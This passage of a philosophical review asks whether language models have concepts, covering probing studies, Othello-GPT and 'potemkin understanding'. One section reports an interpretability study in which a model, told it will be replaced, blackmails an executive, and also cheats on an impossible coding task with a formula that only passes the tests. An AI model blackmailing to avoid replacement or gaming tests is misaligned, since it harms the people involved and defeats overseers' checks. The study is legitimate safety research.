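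Block allows for missing senses in a different way. Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from early childhood, could say "Water tastes great" and mean what anyone else means, even though few of her beliefs about water rested on the same evidence. Block's preferred theory explains this by giving meaning two components, a concept's role inside the thinker and its link to things outside. Keller's concept of water had a different internal role from other people's but was about the same liquid. The opposite happens on Twin Earth, where people whose concepts have the same internal roles as ours refer to a different liquid.

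A text-only model could have the internal component, and it could also have the external one if it can inherit reference from human writing. A model trained on English and one trained on the imaginary English* would then share the internal component but not the external one.

### Whether correlations are inferences

In English text, "prime" is often followed by "minister", but people don't use this connection to make inferences about prime numbers. Block leaves such connections out of a concept's role because he counts only effects that play a part in inference, decision-making or similar processes. He compares this to the culinary role of herring, which includes what cooks do with them but not the fact that they may amuse penguins. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* likewise bases an expression's meaning on what people do with it, not on what they associate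 with it.

Freire and colleagues doubt that the theory applies to language models, because the models' processing may not resemble the inferences the theory describes. But a model trained on correlations can learn to do more than reproduce them. The networks that grokked modular arithmetic were trained only on equations, yet they developed circuits that compute the answers to new ones. Researchers could test whether a large model does anything similar with primes by intervening on its representations. If they changed its representation of "91 is 7 × 13" to that of "91 has no divisors except 1 and 91", a model that infers whether a number is prime from its divisors should change its answer about whether 91 is prime.

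The objection therefore weakens much of the evidence that models have conceptual roles, though it doesn't rule out that they do. Piantadosi and Hill rely largely on models' success at tasks and on the geometry of their vectors. Geometry is a poor guide to inference because words like "hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts and can easily have similar vectors, even though what follows from one is usually false of the other.

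Mistakes raise a further problem, which Block traces to Saul Kripke. A person who says that 57 + 65 is 5 may be adding badly, or he may be correctly using another operation that matches addition in every other case. Similarly, a model that calls 91 prime might have made a mistake about primes, or it might have a slightly different concept. A natural test might be whether the model withdraws its answer when shown the factors, as most people would. Block notes that some philosophers favour this solution, while others think that two speakers could make all the same corrections and still mean different things. He calls conceptual role semantics more a framework than a theory, partly because its supporters disagree about which inferences count and what to do about errors.

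### From descriptions to concepts

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that text alone can produce a human-like network of concepts. The study used a reverse dictionary task, in which the model reads a description and has to supply the word. "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" should both lead to "moon". The main model was Llama 3 70B, a text-only base model. Most of the tests used 1,854 everyday objects.

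With one worked example in the prompt, the model gave the right word or a listed synonym 79.5% of the time. With 24 examples, all for other objects, it reached 89.5%. Xu and colleagues also tried to mislead the model by including the description they were about to ask about, paired with a wrong label such as a random letter. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly gave the right word instead, so it wasn't just looking up the description in the prompt.

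They then recorded the vector from which the model was about to produce each word, and calculated how similar every pair of objects was. With one example in the prompt, these similarities had a correlation of 0.80 with those from 120 examples, and with 24 examples the correlation was 0.97. The relations between the concepts therefore became nearly the same whatever the examples were, which fits the reply to holism.

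The similarities also matched human judgements better than those from FastText, a set of word embeddings:

| Comparison with people | Llama 3 70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ratings of how similar two words are | 0.776 | 0.464 |
| Choosing the odd one out of three objects | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Sorting objects into categories such as animals and food | 90.6% | 77.9% |

Random guessing would pick the odd one out a third of the time, and disagreement between people limits any method to about 67.7%. The model did worst where people had chosen by colour or texture.

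Xu and colleagues also ranked things along scales such as the size of animals. They drew a line from the vector for the smallest animal (an ant) to the vector for the largest (a whale) and measured how far along it each other animal lay. They did the same for 52 combinations of category and attribute. The rankings correlated with human ratings above 0.5 in 48 of them, and the median correlation was 0.82.

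Finally, they used brain scans of three people who had looked at photographs of 720 of the objects. A linear formula fitted to the model's vectors partly predicted the brain's response to objects left out of the fitting, and worked especially well in visual areas that respond to categories such as faces and places. In areas that handle the early stages of vision, vectors based on human similarity judgements explained more of what the model's vectors missed.

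Xu and colleagues conclude that predicting text can lead a model to the right conceptual roles. The reverse dictionary partly supports this, since going from a description to the thing it describes is a simple inference. The comparisons with people show that the model's concepts are similar to each other in roughly the way people's are. This is a weaker result, because a model could get all these similarities right and still draw bad inferences. Xu and colleagues also warn that models may not use this structure when they generate ordinary text. Their comparisons with people mostly concern concrete objects, while the theory's strongest examples are abstract concepts.

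### What comes to mind for abstract words

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested language models on abstract words and found large differences from people. They repeated a psychological experiment in which people listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The instructions gave "hug, friends, joy, sun" as example answers for "sympathy". The answers fall into four categories: things people can sense or do, emotions and other internal states, social situations, and verbal associations. For each category, the researchers measured whether the words that drew many such answers from people also drew many from the model, then averaged the four correlations.

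None of the 21 models scored above 0.375, while the researchers estimated a correlation of 0.974 for two groups of people. The two highest-scoring models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 8B, are text-only, but many of the others also learned from images. Emotions and internal states made up 32.5% of people's answers, but only 8% to 14% of those from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Verbal associations made up 26% of people's answers and 45% to 48% of the three models'. The models' answers resembled each other's more than they resembled people's, so people and models seem to differ systematically.

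A second experiment, with 235 abstract words and different categories, gave almost the same result. The best model reached 0.37, compared with 0.92 between groups of people. For concrete words, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53, which is still far below the human figure, though Chlapanis and colleagues take this to show that the gap is specific to abstract concepts.

Neither changing the prompt nor using larger models closed the gap. The three leading models stayed at 0.35 or below when asked for twelve properties instead of four, and when told to answer like an ordinary person. Later training on instructions may be part of the cause, since two base models reached 0.41 and 0.45, but these are also low. The coding of the answers probably makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. A language model classified the models' answers, while human coders classified people's, and different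 coders often disagree. This lowers the correlation between models and people without lowering the one between groups of people. But when two of the researchers classified a sample of the answers themselves, the results hardly changed.

The models did much better when the question named the attribute. The best model's ratings of 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as how closely a word relates to emotion, had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against a human ceiling of about 0.87. On 93 words that appeared in both the rating task and the first listing task, the average model reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing. Knowing that a word relates to emotion and mentioning it unprompted are evidently separate abilities.

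A supporter of conceptual role semantics can therefore say that the models have most of the connections but don't use them as readily. On Block's account, a role includes the effects a thought would have in other circumstances, and being asked about emotion is one such circumstance. The supporter can add that listing whatever comes to mind is association, not inference, and so isn't part of a concept's role. But judging how similar two words are isn't inference either, so anyone who dismisses the listing experiments for this reason must also give less weight to most of the human comparisons by Xu and colleagues.

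The results also raise a problem for using "justice" as an example. People responded to abstract words largely with feelings, situations and things they can perceive, whereas the example was supposed to favour text-only models because nobody can see or touch justice. If these responses reflect how people understand such words, much of an abstract concept's role consists of connections to experience, and "justice" may have less in common with "prime number" than Piantadosi and Hill's argument implies.

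## The view that a concept is an internal state with a job

The needle of a fuel gauge moves with the amount of fuel in the tank. Drivers use it to decide when to stop for petrol, and a stuck needle can mislead them. Many philosophers explain representation in brains in roughly this way. On this view, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. A language model therefore has a concept of months, or at least an important part of one, if one of its internal states represents months in this way.

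The view appeals to people who experiment on models, because each condition suggests a measurement. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the conditions into tests:

- **Information.** The network's activity carries information about a property. Researchers train a probe to read the property and check it on new examples.
- **Use.** The network uses this information for its task. Researchers erase the information and check whether the output gets worse in the way one would expect.
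- **Misrepresentation.** The state can be wrong about a particular input. Researchers take an input on which the network fails, correct the state and check whether the output improves.

### Testing for grammatical number

In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", the verb must agree with "boy", not with the nearer noun "keys". A network that gets such sentences right needs some way to track whether the subject is singular or plural.

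In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) looked for a representation of grammatical number in the text-only model BERT. A linear probe could read the number of nouns and verbs almost perfectly at every layer. When they hid the verb, the vector at its position started with no information about number but had nearly all of it by the middle layers. BERT must have taken this information from elsewhere in the sentence.

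To test for use, they erased the information. A linear probe reads number along some direction θ, so they removed the part of each vector **r** that lies along θ:

**r**′ = **r** − (θ · **r** / ‖θ‖²) θ

If θ is (1, 1) and **r** is (3, 1), the inner product is 4 and ‖θ‖² is 2. Subtracting 2 × (1, 1) from **r** leaves (1, −1), whose inner product with θ is zero. The researchers then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could detect grammatical number. BERT's accuracy in choosing the verb fell roughly in step with the information lost.

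BERT has separate directions for number in nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb directions from nouns, or the noun directions from verbs, barely hurt BERT's performance. This makes it less likely that the erasure simply damaged the network. It also means that BERT has no single state for "plural", even though one probe trained on nouns and verbs together could detect the number of both.

Harding's test for use requires more than a drop in accuracy. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing number changes each to 50%, that is the expected effect. If the model instead moved to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its score might also fall, but it would still distinguish singular from plural. The erasure must also leave other information alone. If it scrambled the model's record of which noun is the subject, the verb could go wrong for that reason. Harding proposes training probes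 for other properties and checking that their readings stay about the same. No one can check every property, so the evidence for use is always a matter of degree.

The test for misrepresentation has a precedent in *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), which studied a text-only LSTM, a type of network that reads one word at a time and updates a memory. The study compared sentences where the network chose the right verb with sentences where it chose the wrong one, all with a distracting noun between subject and verb. When the network chose the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, and their accuracy fell below 50% after the distracting noun. A memory with no information about number would give about 50%, so a lower figure suggests that the network was now storing the wrong number. Harding treats this as the difference between misrepresenting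 a property and not representing it.

Giulianelli and colleagues then paused the network just after the subject, shifted its state slightly to move the probe's reading towards the correct grammatical number, and let the network process the rest of the sentence as usual. Its accuracy on the verb rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences made by replacing the words with random ones of the same grammatical type. For "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network originally scored the wrong verb, "suggest", slightly higher than "suggests" (−5.70 against −5.75). After the correction, "suggests" scored −5.69 and "suggest" −6.44, while the scores of the earlier words barely changed.

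This is good evidence that the stored number caused the choice of verb. It is weaker evidence of misrepresentation, because the researchers shifted the state towards the right answer in every sentence. Some of the improvement may have come from strengthening a weak signal rather than reversing a wrong one.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves the third test, misrepresentation, out of its criteria. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. It also objects that Harding makes claims about what a model represents less general by tying each representation to a particular task. Without the third test, a theory still has to determine what a state is about.

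### Where a standard of error could come from

To correct a state, researchers need to know what it is supposed to track. Millière and Buckner explain the problem with a frog that has a neural state caused by flies and occasionally by bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Most theories of this kind therefore appeal to function. The frog's state has the job of detecting flies if frogs with this state survived because they caught flies. The state is then wrong when a bee triggers it. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows that learning can also give a state its job, since learning and natural selection can both stabilise a state because it helps with some task.

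Training a network is a selection process of this sort, because it keeps changes that reduce the loss. This gives a clear standard for judging states that track grammar. Tracking whether the subject is singular or plural helps a model predict verbs, which explains why training produced a state that does so. If the state indicates a plural subject when the subject is singular, it is failing at its job.

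But grammatical number, unlike January, is a property of text. According to Millière and Buckner, Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that next-token prediction is the wrong kind of objective for giving a model's internal states a job that concerns the world. The loss rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. If a text's author believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a base model does better by predicting "Sydney". One could therefore say that training gives the model's states the job of tracking writing about Australia, not Australia itself.

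Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière answer in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that later training can give internal states the job they lack. People rate a model's answers at least partly on accuracy, so training on those ratings preserves internal states because they contribute to accurate answers. This gives those states the function of tracking facts. The states also need a causal connection to the facts, which they have through the people who wrote the training texts.

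Images and a body are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting both conditions. A text-only model could meet them, while a model trained on captioned images might not, if its training never rewarded representing the world accurately. Mollo and Millière do not claim that a model meeting these conditions understands anything or knows what its words mean.

One difficulty is that raters reward what they believe. If most of them think that Sydney is the capital, training will favour "Sydney" again, and the state's function would seem to be to track the raters' opinions. Mollo and Millière could reply that selection is always indirect. Natural selection favoured frogs for what they swallowed, yet it still makes sense to say that their detectors are for flies. A state's function depends on the best explanation of why it succeeded. If accurate answers usually got high ratings because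 they were accurate, tracking the truth explains the success better than tracking opinion does. This reply works well for capitals but less well for subjects on which raters are often wrong. The problem disappears where developers reward answers that a computer can check, such as solutions to arithmetic problems.

The proposal also has the odd consequence that a model's vectors could acquire the job of representing months without behaving any differently. This could happen if later training left the model's circle of months almost unchanged but preserved it for a new reason. People who think that function depends on history will accept this, but anyone who wants to identify a model's concepts from its present activity will not.

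Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give training in general more credit. They collect five conditions from different theories of representation: carrying information, causing behaviour, supporting ordinary patterns of reasoning, sharing the structure of what is represented, and having emerged through selection. They argue that language models meet all five but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires.

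Beckmann and Queloz mention a less demanding view of error, on which a concept can be misapplied as long as other people can judge its use as correct or incorrect. Language models plausibly meet this standard, since users often correct them. But the standard then comes from the users, much as a fuel gauge gets its job from the people who build and read it, so the view won't satisfy anyone who wants the model's states to have a meaning of their own.

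### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024, a team at Anthropic led by Adly Templeton used a sparse autoencoder to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that could process images as well as text. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one feature responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in other languages, and to pictures of it. The feature reached its strongest activity only when the input concerned that bridge. Another feature responded to transport infrastructure in general, from trains and ferries to wormholes.

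Templeton and colleagues then fixed the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude ordinarily said it didn't have one, but now it said, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its orange colour and its cables. It also steered other conversations back to the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version, called Golden Gate Claude.

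The feature clearly passes the test for information. The evidence for use is strong but slightly indirect, because the feature was set to ten times its maximum, far outside the range in which it normally works. This shows what the feature can make the model do, but switching it off and asking for the name of the orange bridge in San Francisco would show more about its ordinary role.

Claude's claim to be a bridge was an error, but the researchers forced it. A mistake Claude made without intervention would be a better test of misrepresentation. For example, Lisbon has a red suspension bridge that looks a lot like the Golden Gate. Suppose Claude mistook it for the Golden Gate in a photograph while the Golden Gate feature was active, but named it correctly once researchers suppressed the feature. The feature would then have misrepresented what was in the photograph.

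### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A later Anthropic study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), gives much more detail about use. The researchers examined 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, in which a character experiences it. They averaged the model's vectors over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They then removed the directions along which the vectors varied most in emotionally neutral text, which left one direction for each emotion.

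These directions responded to emotional situations even when the text didn't name the emotion. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased activity along the "terrified" direction. The difference appeared only in the later layers, after the network had combined the number with the rest of the message.

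The axis along which the emotion directions varied most also correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (0.81), and the second axis correlated with their ratings of how intense it is (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues give this result little weight, because simple word embeddings might show the same pattern.

The interventions are more informative. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs from a set of 64 activities and turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised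 its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a direction closely matched the direction's original correlation with the scores (a correlation of 0.85 between the two).

The researchers also tested the directions in situations where models sometimes misbehave. In one, an AI assistant learns from company emails that a new system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, the model has to write a program that adds up a list faster than is realistically possible. The tests use evenly spaced numbers, so the model can cheat with a formula that fails on other lists. The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive or cheated when the researchers added or subtracted a direction at a strength of 5% of the typical length of the model's vectors.

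| Change | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The blackmail experiment used an earlier version of the model because the final one too often identified the scenario as a test. Across seven impossible programming tasks, cheating rose from about 5% when the researchers strongly subtracted "desperate" to about 70% when they strongly added it. On the list task, adding "desperate" changed the model's behaviour but left no visible trace in its writing.

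Harding requires the output to change in an expected way, which matters here because almost any large disturbance will alter a model's behaviour. The effects were fairly specific. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so unpleasantness alone doesn't explain the results. Adding a little "angry" increased blackmail, but adding a lot reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and gave up its leverage. Adding "loving" made the model agree with users more readily. For example, it told someone who believed that their paintings predicted the future to stop fearing the gift. Subtracting "loving" made the model harsher.

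It is less clear what these states could be wrong about. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the directions mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, and they found no direction that continuously records one character's state. The model uses the same directions for the user, the assistant and people in stories. If "desperate" is active while the model writes as the assistant, it might represent the assistant as desperate, or it might only help produce text that a desperate character would write. In the second case, it isn't obvious that the state could be wrong. It is clearer what would count as a mistake about a user. Suppose a user jokes about being ruined and the model replies with alarm. If the reply becomes appropriate when researchers reduce "desperate", the state was wrong about the user. None of this implies that the model feels anything, as Sofroniew and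 colleagues stress.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three kinds of understanding:

- **Conceptual understanding.** The model connects different descriptions of the same thing through one feature, as it does for the Golden Gate Bridge.
- **State-of-the-world understanding.** The model connects features into facts that could have been otherwise, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes.
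- **Principled understanding.** The model replaces many memorised facts with a compact procedure that explains them. The networks that grokked modular addition did this when they stopped relying on a stored table.

Each kind builds on the one before, but a model that reaches the highest tier still uses cruder methods. It may answer one question with a general procedure and the next by repeating a memorised phrase. Beckmann and Queloz therefore think it makes more sense to ask which mechanism handles a given task than whether language models as a class understand.

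The tiers also help show where this view disagrees with conceptual role semantics. A feature that unifies descriptions of the bridge could pass all the tests in this section even if the model could infer very little from them. A follower of Block would say that such a feature is not enough for a concept, and that at least some of the second tier is necessary.

### Reading and changing a board

The best-known evidence for the second tier comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times after a player places it, so a list of moves does not directly record who owns which square.

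In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3". They gave it no rules, no picture of the board and no ordinary text. It learned to predict legal next moves almost without fail, though there are far too many possible games to memorise. Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

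These first probes were nonlinear, so they might have been working out the board themselves rather than reading it from the network. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that linear probes were enough if they classified squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The network recorded the board this way, which makes sense because it has to predict both players' moves. The result also shows that the categories researchers bring to a network may not be the ones it uses.

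The decisive experiments changed the network's internal record of the board. For example, after black opens with F5, white has one disc, on D4, and black has four, on E4, D5, E5 and F5. White can legally play D6, F4 or F6. If E4 were white instead, F4 would no longer be legal, because it would not trap any black discs, but C6, E6 and G6 would become legal. If the network uses its record of the board, changing the record of E4 alone should change its predictions in the same way.

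Li and colleagues made changes of this kind mid-game, and Nanda and colleagues did so simply by adding to the vectors. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, so the network can't have been recalling similar games.

Othello-GPT therefore has states that carry information about the squares, and it uses them to choose moves. The rules also provide a standard for when those states are wrong. Millière and Buckner say that the model appears to have a world model in a minimal sense, meaning a set of states whose relations mirror those of some domain and whose success depends on this match. They add that it is more controversial whether ordinary language models have anything similar for the real world. Othello has fixed rules and complete information, and every training example is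 a legal game.

### Local rules and tests of coherence

According to Millière and Buckner, later analyses suggest that Othello-GPT has no single, compact procedure for working out the board. It seems to combine many local rules, which sometimes conflict but together usually give the right answer. Critics call this a "bag of heuristics". For example, if the opponent has just played A4 and already holds C4, one rule might assign any disc on B4 to the opponent.

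Keyon Vafa and colleagues argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that naming legal moves is a poor test of whether a network has a coherent model. In Connect 4, players drop discs into seven columns, and most columns stay open for most of the game. A program that named a column without tracking the board would nearly always name a legal move.

They proposed looking at longer continuations. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the same continuations are legal after both, and a coherent model should treat the sequences alike. If they lead to different positions, some continuation will usually be legal after one but not the other, and the model should be able to tell which.

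They applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models almost always produced legal turns, and probes could usually tell where the taxi was. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' directions, it contained many streets that don't exist, some of them running across other streets. The models also performed badly when forced to take detours. In Othello, a model trained on randomly generated legal games did well on the tests, while one trained on championship games did badly, although both mostly made legal moves. Random games contain a much wider range of positions, which probably explains the difference.

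In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested what a trained model carries over to a new task. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions well. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, this should have led it to Newton's law of gravity. Instead, the formulas that best described its predictions were nonsensical and varied with the solar systems the researchers used. In Othello, models tended to treat two boards as alike if they allowed the same next moves, even if many of the discs differed.

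The last result matters for the theory of functions. Training rewarded these models for predicting legal next moves, so one could argue that their states have the job of tracking legal moves, and track the discs only as far as this helps. This is a small-scale version of Butlin's worry. The interventions on Othello-GPT limit this argument, since editing the model's representation of individual squares changed the moves it predicted to match. A model could still record most squares accurately while generalising mainly from the legal moves when it learns something new.

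Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard's *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) also supports the original finding. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found that the models learned similar representations of the board. This makes it less likely that the original representation was peculiar to one network. It doesn't answer Vafa and colleagues, because several networks can share a representation that is reliable in ordinary games and incoherent elsewhere.

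### How much coherence a concept needs

The three tests apply to one state at a time. A network that uses a bag of heuristics could pass them for square E4, provided the heuristics produce a state that later layers use. The heuristics explain how the network arrives at that state, but they don't by themselves show that the state fails to represent the square. The third test requires natural errors, and conflicts between heuristics are a good source of them.

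Requiring a fully coherent model would also rule out many human concepts. People often draw maps of their own city with streets at impossible angles, and they may get lost after one unexpected detour, but they still have concepts of the streets they use every day. Not every concept requires planning, either. Millière and Buckner note that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out several future moves to find a winning one, which some cognitive scientists would require of a world model. But a child can know that a square is black without being able to plan.

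A concept still needs some coherence. A state that affected the answer to only one question, or worked with only one wording, would be closer to a reflex. Evans's generality constraint suggests a reasonable minimum, which is that the system can use the same state in new combinations. The game-playing model comes close to meeting this within its game, because it predicts the right legal moves when one square of an impossible board is changed in its internal state.

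How consistent a model must be to have a concept probably depends on the concept. Someone can have the concept RED while being inconsistent about where red ends and orange begins. PRIME allows less inconsistency because it consists largely of inferences that have to agree with each other. If a model regularly called numbers prime in one context and factored them in another, the state behind its answers would be doing some other job, such as tracking which numbers look prime.

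## The view that the ordinary notion of a concept should be divided or replaced

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It explained the scheme correctly, but when asked to write in it, it used words that don't rhyme. When asked about those words, it recognised that they don't rhyme.

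On the fourth view, there may be no right answer to whether GPT-4o has the concept of this rhyme scheme. It can explain the scheme and notice a violation, but it can't reliably follow the scheme. People who have one of these abilities usually have the others, so "she has the concept" is a convenient summary of all of them. When a system has only some of them, the summary is not very informative, and it would be better to report each ability separately or find new terms.

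### Disagreements about human concepts

Psychologists had trouble with the notion of a concept long before anyone applied it to language models. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they first thought of a concept as a definition, such as "unmarried man" for BACHELOR. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch found that people classify typical members of a category faster and more accurately than atypical ones, which a definition doesn't explain. She proposed that people store a prototype, a set of features that members usually have. Penguins don't fly, but they have enough of the other features to count as birds. Other psychologists proposed that people remember a few examples, such as a metal spoon and a wooden one, and compare new things with those. A fourth theory is that people rely on beliefs about causes. Children insist that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk even if it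 comes to look and behave like a cat, so they can't be judging by its features alone.

Most researchers now accept that people use prototypes, examples and causal theories, even for the same category. The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in *Doing without Concepts* (2009) that if these are different kinds of thing, we learn little about how something works by calling it a concept, so psychologists should drop the notion. The word "jade" similarly turned out to cover two different minerals.

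Nicholas Shea offers a less drastic response, which is to separate a concept from the information that goes with it. Someone planning to hunt birds and someone planning to keep one as a pet draw on different information, but both use the concept BIRD. For Shea, concepts are the parts of deliberate thought that people can freely recombine.

It is less clear how much else a system needs. Shea notes in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* that human deliberation also uses working memory, control over attention, and simulations in systems that specialise in perception, movement or space. For example, a person wondering whether a sofa will fit through a door can imagine turning it. One could define "concept" to require all of this or only free recombination. On the less demanding definition, young children, some animals and some computer systems might have concepts, but we couldn't assume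 that they reason as powerfully as people do.

Shea fixes what "concept" refers to by pointing to the representations people use when they deliberate. He doesn't choose between these definitions, and he leaves his theory open to revision. If those representations turned out not to be freely recombinable, he would correct the theory, but it would still be about the same representations. For now, he recommends stating which attributes one means by "concept" and what those attributes explain.

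This advice is useful for studying language models. McCoy and colleagues' evidence that networks combine words and roles systematically supports the claim that they have concepts under the narrow definition, but it doesn't show whether a model can simulate moving a sofa.

### Defining a concept and using it

Examiners can test people with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues formalise this by defining an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant string, such as a poem or a definition, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. A keystone is a minimal set of strings such that any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on all of them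 also agrees with it on every other relevant string.

Suppose people only ever take a haiku to be a 5-7-5 poem, a 5-8-5 poem or any poem of three lines. Asking a person for the definition is then enough to tell whether they understand the concept correctly. But a model might give the right definition and still accept a 5-8-5 poem as a haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

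The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Three (Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) are text-only, and the other four also learned from images. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | Average error | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
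| Deciding whether something is an example | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Producing an example that meets set conditions | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Editing something to make it an example or a non-example | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

Mancoridis and colleagues report 0.55 for the first task because they doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean guessing. They didn't double the rates for the other two tasks, since a model can't get half the examples or edits right by guessing. The 40% figures for those tasks are therefore real error rates. The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that doubling inflates the results, but it wrongly halves the figures for all three tasks.

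A model that misuses a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it. To check, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, contradicted itself less than 2% of the time, so this kind of inconsistency isn't inherent in language models. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, contradicted itself only 2% of the time but got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, so a model can evidently be consistent and still misuse a concept.

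All these models date from 2025 or earlier, but later studies have found similar gaps. *KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models in Korean on sets of questions that require the same knowledge but make it increasingly hard to apply. No model did better at the third level than at the second. Among three Korean models, failures to apply knowledge rose from 37.3% of all failures at the first level to 76.9% at the third. When the researchers gave the models the knowledge they needed, seven of the eight scored at least 83.3% at the second level, but scores at the third still ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%.

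*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) found that models that don't reason in writing first correctly named a teammate's false belief 99.7% of the time when asked directly, but did much worse when they had to act on such beliefs in a game. Chlapanis and colleagues found a similar gap in models that could rate how closely a word relates to emotion but didn't mention emotion when listing the word's associations.

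### One set of concepts in three tasks

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, used three tasks to measure the similarities between 30 concepts, half of them tools and half reptiles and amphibians. The tasks were listing each thing's features, choosing which of two things was more like a third, and rating the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. Dutch-speaking students in Belgium did the first task, and English speakers in the United States did the other two. The researchers turned each set of answers into a map with similar things close together, then measured how much of the variation in one map's distances could be explained by the distances in another. They did the same for GPT-3, a text-only model.

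| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Listing features and choosing the more similar thing | 96% | 72% |
| Listing features and rating pairs | 84% | under 50% |
| Choosing the more similar thing and rating pairs | 72% | under 50% |

Suresh and colleagues suggest that people draw on a stable core of conceptual knowledge in all three tasks, and that a language model may have no such core because it computes each word's vector from the surrounding text.

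A narrower explanation may be that GPT-3 represented the similarities fairly well but was bad at expressing them as numbers. Its results on the first two tasks agreed with each other as well as people's did on the last two, so the main problem was its ratings. Its feature lists accounted for 89% of the variation in people's ratings, but its own ratings accounted for only 51%. The comparison also favours people, because their maps average over groups (1,003 students produced the feature lists for the full set of words), which removes individual quirks.

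Xu and colleagues later found that, within one task, the similarities between Llama 3 70B's vectors hardly changed when the examples in the prompt changed. This is evidence against the idea that a model's concepts have no stable structure, but it doesn't directly contradict Suresh and colleagues, who varied the task and measured the answers. A model could have a stable structure and use it better in some tasks than in others.

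### Reporting abilities separately

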